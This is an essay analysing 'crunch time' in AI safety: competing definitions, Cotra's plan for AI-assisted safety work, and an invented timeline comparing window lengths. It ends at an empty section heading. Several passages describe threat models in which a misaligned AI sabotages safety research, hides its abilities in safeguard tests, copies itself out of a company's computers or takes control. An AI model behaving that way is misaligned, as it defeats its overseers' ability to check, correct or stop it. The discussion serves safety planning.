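# Crunch time in AI safety: what it means and how long it would last

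## Where the idea of crunch time comes from

In AI safety, "crunch time" means a short critical period around the arrival of transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did). People who use the term expect decisions and safety work to matter more during that period than in the years before it. Some think it would last a few months, others several years.

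The length of crunch time matters because it limits what people can still do once it has begun. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk and has funded research on it, gave the example of a pandemic stockpile in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit. Building up a supply of masks and vaccines takes a long time, however much labour is available. A country that starts when crunch time begins might manage it if the period lasts six years, but probably would not if it lasts twelve months. So the practical questions are when crunch time begins, how long it lasts, and what should be ready beforehand.

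### The basic terms

Transformative AI is defined by comparison with past economic growth. The leading economies grew by well below 1% a year before the Industrial Revolution and have grown by about 2% a year for the last century or more. A chatbot that drafts letters would not change that rate. AI systems and robots that could together gather the raw materials, run the chip factories and build more AI systems and robots might raise it many times over, which would make them transformative.

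Automation of AI research means that AI systems do the research and engineering that companies use to make better AI systems. It is already under way. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that AI systems wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic are among the paper's co-authors. Code is only part of research, though, and Anthropic reports that AI systems completed 26% of its research and development with only high-level human supervision in August 2026.

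Automated AI research could speed itself up. If an AI system finds a way to train its successor with half the computing power, the company can use the computing power it saves to train a stronger successor or run more copies. Either way, it has more research labour for the next round. Chan and colleagues concentrate on software improvements because a company can put a better model to work almost at once, whereas better chips require factories that take years to build. They estimate that once AI does all the research, even today's pace of efficiency gains would multiply the automated workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. Progress could be slowed by easy discoveries running out, by experiments' need for computing power, and by training runs that can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues think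 the feedback loop could overcome these obstacles, but they call the evidence preliminary and mixed.

An intelligence explosion is an AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. Cotra gives the example of ten years' worth of expected progress arriving in a year or two, or even in six months. A feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research would not guarantee an explosion. Engineers have long used software running on better computer chips to design still better chips, and that is not considered an explosion. If AI is different, it is because machines would take over more of the work from people.

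Takeoff is the passage from AI that begins to speed up AI research or the economy to AI far beyond human ability. In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky held a long online debate over whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own abilities very quickly. Cotra finds that people who worry about AI still disagree widely about the speed of takeoff, with some expecting it to overturn society in about a week and others expecting that to take five years. In a one-week takeoff, a system that researchers found merely helpful could be beyond their control within days. Five years would give legislatures time to pass laws and companies time to test several generations of models.

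Takeoff would lead to superintelligence, which is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. AlphaFold, a system that predicts how proteins fold, does not qualify because it excels at only one task. An AI that was a little better than the best virologist at virology and the best engineer at engineering would come closer. Cotra expects AI that beats every human expert at any job that can be done remotely from a computer, probably in the early 2030s. Superintelligence is some way beyond that. In the most extreme scenario she describes, people would be to it roughly what cats or mice are to people.

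### From forum posts to a podcast

In ordinary English, crunch time is the rush before a deadline. By 2010, some people worried about AI were applying the phrase to the whole present era, a period of decades. Eli Tyre (2021) gave it a much narrower sense in *How do we prepare for final crunch time?*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong. The post starts from a claim Tyre had sometimes heard about alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what their makers intend. According to the claim, researchers will do most of that work in the last few years or months before transformative AI, because only then will they know what such AI looks like and have realistic systems to experiment on.

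Tyre reasoned that if the claim was true, the job in 2021 was mostly to equip whoever would be working in that last stretch. He called this stretch of a few months to a few years "final crunch time" to distinguish it from "crunch time", by which he meant this century. His strategic suggestions included getting alignment researchers positions at the cutting edge of AI development, where their work could go into real systems. He also suggested that individual researchers learn the relevant fields in advance and find out by trial how much rest makes them most productive.

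In the replies, one reader asked who would declare crunch time and in what circumstances, a problem that has persisted. The reader warned that people who had not settled this in advance might spend far too much of the available time arguing about it. Another described "fire drills", in which a team spends a week or a day pretending that a leading company has just announced a breakthrough. Later writers mostly dropped the word "final", and "crunch time" took on the narrow meaning as well as the wide one.

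The ambiguity shows in *Is it crunch time yet? If so, who can help?*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people trying to work out how to do the most good. One respondent thought it was not yet crunch time and advised newcomers to follow a normal plan, such as a good doctorate in AI, because much better help in five or ten years was worth more than weak help now. The same respondent was confident that some other safety researchers, though probably fewer than half, would say crunch time had come or was very close. Polling them could not have settled much without an agreed meaning of the term.

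In *What's going on with 'crunch time'?* (20 January 2023), Rose Hadshar tried to define the term, starting from the set of decisions that affect how transformative AI turns out. Other writers treated the idea as already familiar. *Slowing AI*, a post about buying time before dangerous AI arrives, begins by noting that people often assert that time will be more valuable in crunch time, "shortly before critical models are deployed". *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* reports occasionally hearing that most of the relevant safety work will happen at crunch time and that present work is marginal. The post suggests that people who say this may be short of ideas, but grants that the reasoning has some logic. By then the phrase had also reached general readers: the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström named his newsletter *Crunch Time for Humanity*, after concluding in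 early 2023 that transformative AI might be years rather than decades away.

Cotra's interview with Rob Wiblin spread the narrow sense further. Wiblin recorded it for the 80,000 Hours podcast on 20 October 2025, when Cotra was a senior adviser at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large grantmaker. She had led its technical AI safety funding in 2024, and has since joined METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own. The episode came out in February 2026, and *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan...* (Wiblin, 2026) summarises it in writing. Another podcast, Cognitive Revolution, then ran the interview under the title *It's Crunch Time*.

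The intended audience changed along with the definition. Tyre wrote for the few hundred people he imagined doing the decisive research. Cotra tied crunch time to the automation of AI research inside AI companies, and argued that news of it should prompt a conversation across the whole of society. She therefore wants companies to publish evidence of how much their AI systems are speeding up their own work.

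### The companies' plan to use AI for safety work

Wiblin and Cotra spent much of the interview on a plan that makes crunch time matter to AI companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all intend to have AI systems do a growing part of the work of making later systems safe, according to Cotra's reading of their public statements as of October 2025. She adds that some of them are more explicit than others about expecting a particular crunch time. Chan and colleagues quote OpenAI as using agents that run code for "training, evaluating, and securing future models", so some of this work has already begun at OpenAI, at least.

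The plan is to use the first AI systems that can do serious research to help align the next generation, and to help control it where researchers cannot be sure of its aims. Each generation then does the same for its successor. Cotra would also direct AI labour at other problems. AI systems could find and patch security holes in power grids before attackers exploit them, speed up the detection of new pathogens, or help rival governments find a compromise.

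Wiblin asked her why people should wait for crunch time if AI can help with these problems. She agreed that, to some extent, they should not wait. She concentrates on the period because she thinks time may be short then and AI labour will be at its most adaptable. Systems that are good at AI research can build the skills that other systems lack, so a developer could have them produce an AI that is good at biodefence or moral philosophy when the market has not supplied one.

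Cotra says the plan needs a period when AI is capable enough to change safety research but not yet uncontrollable. She adds that people must be able to notice this period coming, and that it must last at least six months or a year without any drastic slowdown. If AI went from useful to superintelligent in days or weeks, nobody would have time to redirect anything. The plan could also fail if AI systems became superb at AI research while remaining poor at everything else, because they could then give little help with safety research even if people noticed the warning. Cotra partly answers this concern by saying that much safety research closely resembles ordinary machine-learning work, and that safety researchers she knows already get large speed-ups from AI. Chan and colleagues add that AI systems working on their own have produced better solutions to one AI safety research problem than human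 experts did.

A misaligned AI would have reason to do alignment research badly, and Cotra points out that it would have the same reason to do biodefence badly, since a well-defended humanity is harder to overpower. Checking everything the AI produces would become the bottleneck, but people who check little give the AI the power to take control. Chan and colleagues describe reliable oversight by AI systems as an unsolved challenge and report that recent generations have become harder to oversee. The evidence that AI can do useful safety work is currently stronger than the evidence that people can tell when it has done so honestly.

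Competition could defeat the plan even if the technical problems were solved. A company that moves its AI systems from capabilities research to safety gives its rivals a chance to catch up, and it would be most tempted not to move them when progress was fastest. Wiblin noted in the February 2026 summary that no company had given a figure for the share of AI labour it would redirect. Cotra hopes that clear evidence of having only six to eighteen months left would make it easier for companies to agree to redirect labour together.

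### Three definitions in use

A claim about the length of crunch time needs an event that opens the period (a start marker) and an event that closes it (an end marker). The time between them is the window. The available definitions put the markers in different places:

- For Hadshar, crunch time is a concentrated period of important decisions about transformative AI that people can still influence.
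- For Cotra, it is the interval between the automation of AI research and the arrival of AI too powerful for humans to control.
- For those who hold the view that Tyre took as his premise, it is the last few years or months before transformative AI, in which researchers do most of the safety work.

Some writers doubt that crunch time is a distinct period. Hadshar herself acknowledged that the important decisions might never bunch together, and if AI abilities also rise smoothly, no particular date separates crunch time from the years before it.

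## Crunch time as a concentration of important decisions

Hadshar weights each decision that affects how transformative AI turns out by how much difference it makes to the outcome and how easily someone can influence it. Past decisions have no weight, since nobody can influence them any more. Plotted over time, the weighted decisions form a curve, and crunch time in Hadshar's sense is a tall bulge in that curve, if there is one. She stresses that nobody knows the curve's shape.

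Her post gives no examples of these decisions, but a commenter listed several, including passing a law, shutting down a model that behaves badly, choosing the reward function (the rule that scores a model's behaviour during training), and releasing a particular model on a particular day, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The commenter also counted slower things that hardly look like decisions, such as the public's enthusiasm for chatbots, which affects what companies choose to build.

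The ChatGPT release shows how the weights would work. If another company would have released a similar chatbot three months later, OpenAI's decision was only as important as getting the chatbot boom about three months earlier. A senior colleague at OpenAI might have been able to delay the release, but a civil servant in Paris could have done nothing. Hadshar makes the same point about access by asking how many steps separate a person from the US president. Strictly speaking, everyone has their own curve, although she doubts that the curves differ wildly.

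### What the concept is for

Hadshar sees three uses for the concept when a cluster exists or is likely enough. One is as a signal to change how one works, by acting on the outcome directly instead of getting into a better position to act later. The podcast Cognitive Revolution used it that way in its 2026 introduction to the Cotra interview, which described crunch time as "arguably here now" and urged listeners to stop waiting and get involved.

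"Crunch time" can also be shorthand for a lot of information. Hadshar imagines a situation in which fifteen things seem to have happened, some more certainly than others, and together they make fifty other things likely soon.

Finally, it can help many people act together. In the replies to *How do we prepare for final crunch time?*, one reader imagined people with other careers who would turn to AI alignment once someone gave the signal, like sleeper agents. Another pointed to BioNTech, which worked on cancer before developing a Covid vaccine.

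These uses need different amounts of agreement. A researcher can decide alone that it is time to stop studying and start acting. A network of sleeper agents needs most of its members to accept the signal at about the same time. The shorthand works only if speaker and listener understand it in the same way.

### Cases that strain the definition

A window of one day and a window of five years both fit Hadshar's definition, but they call for very different behaviour. For one day, a company's safety team can cancel everything else and go without sleep, but it has to rely on the people and tools it already has. Over five years, the team can hire, run experiments and change its mind, but it can't keep going without sleep. An essay on the LessWrong Curated Podcast (2022) was prompted by people who had put parts of their normal lives on hold because they saw AI as an emergency. Its first principle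 is that the time-scale of the emergency matters. Hadshar thinks periods as different as a day and five years may be better treated separately. This seems right, because a warning that crunch time is coming is not much use without a rough duration.

The best way to prepare also depends on how many people are making the decisions. If the head of one company must choose whether to release a model that the company's own testers distrust, the best preparation is to have that person's trust already and the argument ready. If thousands of officials, engineers and investors are each making choices, personal access to any one of them achieves little, and public understanding or professional norms would do more. Hadshar's curve could look the same in both situations, because it adds up the weights without showing how many people hold them.

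The decisive choices may also lie in the past. An older idea is the "point of no return", when people trying to reduce AI risk lose most of their ability to do so. It could come years before any AI takes control. AI systems might become so profitable, even while they are still fairly weak, that political opposition to slowing them down becomes impossible to overcome. In the bleakest case, where nobody can make advanced AI safe at all, the time to act was perhaps 1837, when Charles Babbage described his design for a general-purpose computer.

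Hadshar's scheme gives no weight to the past, so if the important decisions were clustered there, the curve is low from today onwards. Her definition leaves open whether the highest part of a low curve counts as crunch time. For someone deciding what to do this year, it probably should, because they can only choose among the opportunities that remain, even if the lost ones were much better.

Important decisions are at least as likely to fall into several clusters as into one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) sorts the problems that rapid AI progress would raise by when people need to deal with them. Some, including AI takeover and highly destructive technologies, arrive before there is any superintelligence to help. Others may become pressing later, but the chance to influence them closes early. The paper's examples include the governance of space, the treatment of digital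 minds, and mechanisms that could fix one set of values in place permanently. The paper argues that preparing for nanotechnology now has limited value, beyond having some people develop expertise, because it will probably come late. If that sorting is roughly right, crunch time would come at different times for different problems, and someone who works on space governance could reach theirs while the problem itself still looks remote.

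The same thing can happen between professions. Hadshar suggests applying the term by domain, so that AI policy staff in Washington would have one crunch time and people working on a particular safety research agenda another. This seems the most useful change to her definition. A law on testing dangerous models has to be drafted, passed and staffed before the models exist, so the legislators' cluster of important decisions may be over by the time the engineers' cluster begins. However, the term would then be much less useful for coordinating everyone at once.

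Hadshar also considers a window that only one company knows about. Its researchers might see from private results that the next few months will be decisive, while governments and rival companies carry on as normal. She contrasts this with windows known to 5% of the educated public or to most of the world. In the one-company case, only insiders can switch to direct action, and they may have commercial reasons to keep quiet or to persuade themselves that nothing unusual is happening.

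Hadshar says that a cluster of important decisions does not really matter if nobody recognises it with enough confidence. This is true in the sense that such a cluster could not guide action, but the decisions would matter just as much, and people would be making them badly.

### Direct effects against a better position

In a footnote, Hadshar points to another definition she likes, on which crunch time is the period when it is "relatively more important to optimize for direct effects" than to P2B. The term comes from *P₂B*, a post about the intermediate goals that serve almost any final goal, and stands for the deliberately circular "Plan to P2B Better". Someone with almost any goal does well to spend most of their effort gaining resources, knowledge and skill, because these make it easier to gain more of the same. At some point they have to stop accumulating and use what they have, and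 that is when crunch time in this sense begins for them.

The direct-effects definition was proposed in 2022 to replace the point of no return. Critics had objected that a point of no return exists only relative to the means available. For example, whether it is too late to stop a falling ball depends on the strength of the net. The direct-effects definition avoids this objection because its test takes the person's own options into account.

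Suppose training would multiply someone's effectiveness by m, but a share s of the remaining decisions, weighted by importance, would pass while they trained. If their total effect without training is 1, their total effect with training is m × (1 − s), so direct action is better when s is greater than 1 − 1/m. For training that doubles a person's effectiveness, the threshold is half of the remaining weighted decisions.

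Hadshar's cluster and the direct-effects period can therefore each occur without the other. For example, a cluster might last five years, with decisions spread evenly through it and almost none afterwards. A newcomer at the start could take a one-year course that would double their effectiveness. They would miss a fifth of the decisions, but training would still have 2 × 4/5 = 1.6 times the impact of acting at once. Training remains the better choice until only two years are left. Crunch time begins on day one under Hadshar's definition, but three years later for this person under the direct-effects definition.

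If people's influence over AI halved every year as AI systems took over more of the running of things, there would be no concentrated period of important decisions. Hadshar lists a gradual decline like this as one way crunch time might never happen. A two-year course that doubled someone's effectiveness would then yield only half as much as acting now (2 × 1/4), because three quarters of the remaining influence would be gone by the time they finished. They should therefore act directly now, and the same would be true in every later year. Anyone whose only alternative to direct work is such a course would always be in crunch time in the direct-effects sense, even without a concentrated period.

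The answer also varies from person to person at any given time. A student whose doctorate would make them five times as effective should keep studying unless more than 80% of the remaining important decisions would be made before they finish. The head of a leading AI company may have few ways left to become even 10% more effective, and any that meant missing more than about 9% of those decisions would not be worth the time.

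AI tools can also affect how much important work falls in crunch time. On the multiplicative model in *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, useful research output depends on how well humans can direct and judge the work of AI systems. Research skill built today would then yield ten times as much output at crunch time, which makes later work matter more and favours building skill now. On the additive model, human research is added to what AI systems produce, and present-day research looks marginal.

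The calculation assumes that a person can measure influence, which nobody can do precisely. The word "relatively" in the definition is also ambiguous. It could mean that direct action must be better than improving one's position, as in the calculation, or only that direct action has become more attractive than it used to be. On the weaker reading, crunch time would be a matter of degree, with no definite start.

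### Whether time is worth more near the end

Both definitions support the common claim that time is worth more shortly before dangerous AI arrives. *Slowing AI* breaks this claim down by asking what extra time is good for and what would be different near the end. It concludes that, roughly, time near the end is more valuable, but that this depends on the goal, and the size of the difference is unclear even for a particular goal.

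The case that work matters more during crunch time is strongest for technical safety research. Near the end, researchers would have more powerful AI tools and a better idea of what the dangerous models look like, so they could choose better problems. *Slowing AI* also mentions the alignment tax, the extra time, money or lost performance involved in building an AI system safely. A company can't make all of these sacrifices until the system exists, because nothing done earlier can replace extra weeks spent testing or retraining it.

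Crunch time would have more mixed effects on government action. Officials would be more aware of AI risk and more willing to act, and new opportunities might appear. But more people would be involved, so each might have less influence, and the world might be changing too fast for ordinary procedures. A government that had already drafted a bill could do much more with a month than one that had yet to hire its first expert.

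Building up the field of AI safety is probably less valuable near the end, because new recruits need time to become useful and someone who joins with a year left may contribute for only a few months. *Slowing AI* lists field-building among the uses of extra time but doesn't discuss how its value changes. The calculation above suggests that it should come early.

Many of the differences depend on whether people realise that the deadline is near. Researchers will not drop long projects, and ministers will not clear their diaries, unless they believe this. If only one company knew, it could still accept the alignment tax, but government action would be harder without wider attention.

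### The missing start marker

The main weakness of Hadshar's definition is that nobody can know when the important decisions are concentrated until it is too late to use that knowledge. To say that crunch time has begun, someone would have to know that this year's decisions matter more than those of the next ten years. Even afterwards, people could disagree about when it happened, because a decision's importance depends on what would have happened otherwise.

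The direct-effects definition is easier to apply to one person's choices, but it requires the same information, because the share of decisions that would be made during a training course depends on all the decisions still to come.

Observers of the same technology reach opposite conclusions. In *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform*, Ruthenis argued that crunch time had not come, because current AI generalises poorly and needs far more data than humans do to learn a skill. His judgement concerns how far the present technology can go, and so how much of the important decision-making lies ahead. The Cognitive Revolution introduction stressed what the systems could already do, including finding unknown security flaws in major operating systems. Neither side could settle the disagreement by pointing to how important decisions are distributed over time.

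Better evidence might narrow the disagreement. Hadshar describes one world where a person's probability that crunch time is under way jumps from 5% to 65%, and another where it hovers at 48% indefinitely. A jump would give people a reason to act. At a steady 48%, people could reasonably disagree about whether to act or keep preparing, depending on how cautious they are. In January 2023, Hadshar wrote that she had seen no work on concrete signs that crunch time was starting. When a commenter asked what people would need to forecast, she replied that the question needed a research team.

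In the meantime she favours scenario planning and having plans ready for particular high-impact events. This avoids much of the problem, because companies and governments can prepare for an event without first establishing that it belongs to a cluster. For example, a company can decide now what it will do if a model tries to copy itself out of the company's computers, and a government can decide whom it will call.

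## Crunch time as the interval between automated AI research and uncontrollable AI

Ajeya Cotra's definition of crunch time starts from an event inside a company, so it avoids the problem of ranking decisions. Crunch time begins when AI has fully or almost fully automated AI research at the leading company, or perhaps at all the leading companies, and ends when AI becomes too powerful for people to control. In between, people can use the new AI labour to protect themselves from later, stronger systems. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that the systems at the start of the interval might not be very dangerous, but she worries about how soon their successors could be.

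Under this definition, crunch time might never occur, because an AI with exceptional hacking skills could escape human control while people still did most AI research. It might also last for years, if AI took over the research and then ran short of computing power. The intelligence explosion fizzles out this way in some simulations with the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, built to estimate when AI will reach various levels of ability.

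Cotra's plan for using the interval needs a good deal more than the definition does. She stated some of its premises outright, and others came out under Rob Wiblin's questioning:

1. At some stage, AI is very useful for protective work and people can still control it.
2. People can notice that stage as it approaches.
3. It lasts at least six months or a year without a drastic slowdown.
4. The AI is good at more than AI research.
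5. Companies actually move AI labour to protective work.

### A useful stage that people can notice

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity) thinks AI that could take control from humans could also do alignment research as well as the top human experts. A rogue AI would probably have to solve the alignment problem eventually, presumably to keep its own successors loyal. So there would probably be a period before any loss of control when somebody had AI capable of this research.

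This is a fairly good argument that the useful ability arrives before the danger, but it leaves open how long before. Carlsmith accepts that the length of the gap could greatly affect how much research gets done. He also points out that people might have a capable AI and still fail to get good work out of it, either because it sabotages the research or because nobody can tell good research from bad.

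Harmful abilities could also arrive before protective ones in a particular field. Wiblin raised the case of a specialised model that designs dangerous viruses before any model understands biology, medicine and society well enough to devise countermeasures. Cotra agreed that people should plan around the order in which they expect abilities to arrive. She would have people specialise now in work where AI seems likely to help least, such as building physical stockpiles.

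This stage is hard to notice. Companies publish benchmark scores, but Cotra pointed out that scores level off near the maximum, and researchers then write a harder test. Benchmarks also tend to overstate how useful AI is in practice, because their tasks are cleaner than real work. METR ran an early trial that let software developers use AI only on randomly chosen tasks, and they took longer on those tasks than on the others. Cotra did not expect that result to last, but she wanted many more trials like it because they measure how useful AI is in real work.

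She most wants to measure the share of a company's code changes that AI both mostly writes and mostly reviews. While people must approve every change, research can go only as fast as they can read. That limit disappears when AI also does the reviewing and managing. The clearest signal would be a company noticing that it is making discoveries faster than before, but she concedes that this would come very late.

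Even a clear signal might stay inside one company. In *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, the leading company is so far ahead that it sells products only slightly better than its rivals' and keeps its best systems for its own research. Cotra would therefore like companies to report their best internal scores every three months, even when they aren't releasing anything. Companies are less willing to reveal how quickly they make discoveries, because a fast pace attracts imitators and a slow one embarrasses them in front of investors.

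She expects rumours would get out anyway, but thinks gossip at San Francisco parties could not justify costly action in Washington or Brussels. On present evidence, people inside the leading company would probably notice the start of crunch time. Whether outsiders would learn of it in time depends heavily on what companies must disclose.

### Long enough, and broad enough

If AI jumped to superintelligence within days or weeks, the premise about how long crunch time lasts would be false, and Cotra thinks people would probably not notice the jump until it was too late. A jump that fast would require a way around months-long training runs, such as a discovery that makes existing models far stronger without retraining. That seems unlikely but possible. An interval of only a few months is much easier to imagine, and it occurs in some of the AI Futures Project's simulations.

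Wiblin questioned Cotra's other failure case, in which AI is good only at AI research. He objected that a system able only to make its successors learn from fewer examples could not take over or invent weapons, so it would not be very troubling in itself. Cotra replied that the trouble comes at the end, because the narrow systems might search through designs almost blindly, with no more general understanding than AlphaFold has, until they hit on one that rapidly becomes general and powerful. In that case, people would know for months that crunch time had begun, have no useful work to give the AI, and then face a sudden jump to superintelligence.

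The extreme version seems unlikely, given how much safety research resembles other AI research, but a milder version looks probable. Cotra expects AI to be weaker at tasks further from software and machine learning. In 2025 she found it much worse at her own work, writing emails and deciding on grants, than at her friends' machine-learning research. A developer can train AI on whether its code ran, but training it to lead thousands of people and robots through a one-year plan is much harder because success takes a year to show.

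In a talk at Anthropic in April 2025, the same difficulty came up for safety research itself. Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, sorts research by how easily people can check it:

- The easiest kind aims to raise a score, and anyone can see whether the score went up.
- Ordinary science is harder, but experiments can test its predictions.
- Conceptual work is hardest, because people can only think about it and argue. One example is an overall case that a new kind of system is safe.

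Carlsmith is much more hopeful about automating the experimental part of alignment research, which could then help with the rest. If he is right, AI would be useful for testing existing models well before anyone could rely on it to judge whether superintelligence would be safe.

Cotra suggests having the AI fill such gaps by building systems with the missing skills, but this would use up part of the window. It might also run into the shortages that Carlsmith describes in alignment, a young field with few examples of good work and few experts to give feedback.

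The size of the gaps is unclear. The AI Futures Project calls its conversion from skill at AI research to general ability "very rough". The plan could therefore work for some problems and fail for others during the same period.

### Whether anyone would redirect the labour

Cotra thinks the most likely reason the plan would fail is that companies never shift enough effort from improving AI to protecting people from it. She considers this more likely than alignment being too hard. Whatever share of effort safety would need, several obstacles make any large shift difficult.

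Wiblin suggested that companies could agree to spend, say, half of their computing power on protective work, so that none would lose its relative position. Cotra replied that this would probably run into serious trouble with antitrust law. Legislation would have to define what counts as safety research. A regulator might need auditors who could ask every team leader at a company what they were working on and understand the answers, and government has few such people. Large corporations are also bad at changing direction suddenly, and Wiblin imagined one debating the change until crunch time was nearly over.

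People outside the companies could do some of the protective work. A foundation could spend billions of dollars on AI labour, but the leading company might keep its best model to itself. It might also charge a very high price, since it would otherwise use the same chips to train a stronger system. Cotra suggests that a foundation could hedge against high prices by owning chips or shares in chipmakers, though it would still need a deal to run the latest models.

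She bets that at the start of crunch time the leading companies would be within about a month of one another and selling fairly openly. She is much less sure about what happens later, because accelerating growth widens gaps. If ability, measured on some scale, grows 2% a month, a company with a one-month lead is 2% ahead. If growth speeds up to 50% a month, the same lead puts it 50% ahead, and it has less need to please customers.

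Delays in noticing that the window has opened and in reorganising both reduce the time left for protective work. Suppose the window lasts twelve months, people need three to become convinced that it has opened, and companies need four more to move staff and computing power. That leaves five months for protective work. The same delays would use up all of a six-month window. Six months is therefore too short unless companies have prepared beforehand, and Cotra thinks even twelve is not enough to get everything ready. She hopes companies will steadily increase the AI labour they devote to safety as AI improves, so that the final change is small.

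The plan needs all five premises, so someone who gave each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would give the whole plan about a 33% chance. The last premise differs from the others because companies and governments can decide to make it true.

### Other places to put the markers

Other writers divide the same period differently, using some markers based on what AI could do and others based on what people have actually handed over to it.

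The AI Futures Project defines several levels of AI ability. An automated coder could replace the whole coding staff of a leading AI company. A superhuman AI researcher also matches the best human researcher in research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and learning from them, and makes human researchers obsolete. Top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence exceeds the best humans by twice as much as they exceed the median professional.

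Cotra's start marker is closest to the superhuman AI researcher milestone, since coding is only part of research, though her phrase "almost fully" would put it a little earlier. A company whose AI matched its best researchers could still keep people in charge of research, out of caution or habit. It would have passed the milestone as the AI Futures Project defines it, but it is less clear whether it would have automated its research in Cotra's sense.

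A broader usage of "crunch time" starts when society begins to take AI seriously, once AI could do a small but significant share of economic tasks, and ends when AI could do all of them. It builds on an economic model that Tom Davidson used to forecast how much more computing power, adjusted for better algorithms, AI would need to go from doing 20% of tasks to 100%. This usage suits people interested in jobs or investment, but it ends too late to be of much use to those worried about losing control of AI, which might become uncontrollable well before it could do every physical job.

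Carlsmith uses a range of AI ability instead of dates. In this range, his "AI for AI safety sweet spot", AI does a great deal of high-quality safety work but cannot cause a catastrophe, even through the research it produces. If the AI might be secretly working against its developers, staying in the range requires people to be able to check its work for sabotage, stop it from holding back effort, and block other dangerous options, such as copying itself out of the company's computers.

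The length of crunch time depends on how quickly AI passes through this range of ability. If a company held its best system at one level within the range for a year, it would stay in the range for at least that year, provided its precautions held. In the 2025 talk, Carlsmith described the upper limit by comparing the most powerful system a developer has built with the level of ability the developer knows how to make safe. The developer is in trouble when the first exceeds the second, so better safety research raises the limit.

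### One history, six windows

An invented history shows how much the choice of markers matters. Count the months from the point when society wakes up to AI.

- Month 0: AI could do a fifth of economic tasks, and investors and governments begin to treat it as the most important technology of the time.
- Month 24: one company has AI that could replace all its programmers.
- Month 27: that AI starts doing large amounts of good safety research, which the company's staff can check.
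- Month 30: AI does nearly all the company's research.
- Month 33: AI does all of it, and human researchers have nothing to add.
- Month 36: AI matches the top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- Month 39: the company could no longer stop its AI if the AI tried to take control. Nobody knows this.
- Month 45: AI is superintelligent on the AI Futures Project's definition.
- Month 60: AI and robots could do every job.

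| Markers | Opens | Closes | Length of window | Time from opening to loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society's waking up to automation of the whole economy | Month 0 | Month 60 | 60 months | 39 months |
| AI Futures Project: automated coder to superintelligence | Month 24 | Month 45 | 21 months | 15 months |
| AI Futures Project: automated coder to top-expert-dominating AI | Month 24 | Month 36 | 12 months | 15 months |
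| Carlsmith's range | Month 27 | Month 39 | 12 months | 12 months |
| Cotra, counting from almost full automation | Month 30 | Month 39 | 9 months | 9 months |
| Cotra, counting from full automation | Month 33 | Month 39 | 6 months | 6 months |

One person could say crunch time will last five years and another six months, even if they agree about every event, because they define the term differently.

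The last column matters more for planning. Someone who learned in month 0 that crunch time would last five years might start a four-year programme to strengthen defences, which would finish nine months after the company lost the ability to stop its AI. Someone using the automated coder as the start and top-expert-dominating AI as the end would make a smaller mistake in the other direction, believing that three months of useful time had already gone. Forecasts of crunch time's length are hard to compare unless the forecasters name the start and end markers, and even then readers have to ask whether the end marker is the event they are worried about.

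### Why the end is harder to place than the start

The start of Cotra's window is blurry, but people can look for it. A company can count how many of its code changes a human reviewed, check who chose last month's experiments, and ask what would happen if its researchers took a week off. People could still disagree about what counts as "almost fully" automated, and in the invented history they could place the start anywhere within a three-month span.

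The end of crunch time depends on whether people could stop an AI that tried to take control. It is hard to see what test could settle that in advance. Cotra said she would not feel confident that an AI could take over the world even if it scored 100% on every benchmark available in 2025. Harder benchmarks would help only if someone knew which scores meant that an AI could win such a contest. A real attempt would settle the question, but crunch time would already be over by then.

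Testers could have the AI try to get past the company's safeguards under supervision. If it succeeded, they would know that the safeguards can be beaten, but if it failed, they could not be sure that it had tried its hardest, since an AI that wanted power would have reason to hide its abilities. The test would also cover only the methods of escape they had thought to include.

Whether an AI can be controlled depends on people's defences as well as on the AI. A system might be controllable if it ran on isolated computers and staff checked all its work, but not if it managed a company's data centres and reviewed its own safety research. Two companies with equally capable AI could therefore reach the end of crunch time on different dates, and a company could reach it overnight by giving its AI more authority.

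Ability also has more than one dimension. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, warns against picturing progress as a single line ending in superintelligence. Developers could build systems that are narrow, or that pursue only short-term goals, and get many of the benefits with less danger. An AI with moderate skill in hacking, persuasion and long-term planning might be harder to control than one that was far better than any human at chemistry.

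Cotra has described the end of crunch time both as the arrival of radical superintelligence and as the point when AI systems are "uncontrollably powerful or have created unacceptable levels of risk". Suppose that in month 34 of the invented history, AI became able to guide a small group through making a pandemic virus, which many people would call an unacceptable risk. Counting from month 30, crunch time would last four months if it ended with unacceptable risk, nine if it ended with loss of control, and fifteen if it ended with superintelligence. Moving the start between "almost fully" and "fully" automated AI research changes the length by only three months.

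Since the end of the window is unknown, it would be safer for a company to ask at each step whether it can still show that it could contain the next system. Carlsmith favours decisions of this kind over a single long pause, with the standards for going ahead applied afresh at every new level of ability. Such a rule would probably stop a careful company some time before the window really ends, and the company would have to accept the lost time. A careless company could still persuade itself that its safeguards were good enough, so the rule is only as reliable as whoever checks the answer.

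## Crunch time as the period in which most safety work is done

The remaining definition of crunch time is based on how much safety work gets done. It starts from Eli Tyre's premise that most safety work will come just before transformative AI. On this definition, crunch time is the shortest period that contains more than half of all safety work that people and AI systems do before superintelligence arrives.

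The claim assumes that AI will greatly increase the supply of labour. A new human safety researcher takes years to train, whereas a company can start another copy of an AI researcher as soon as it has the computing power to run one. Joe Carlsmith's milestone is an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI that does alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. He argues that with such AI, people could do at least as well as they would have with human labour alone, but much faster.

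### How the window depends on the share of AI labour

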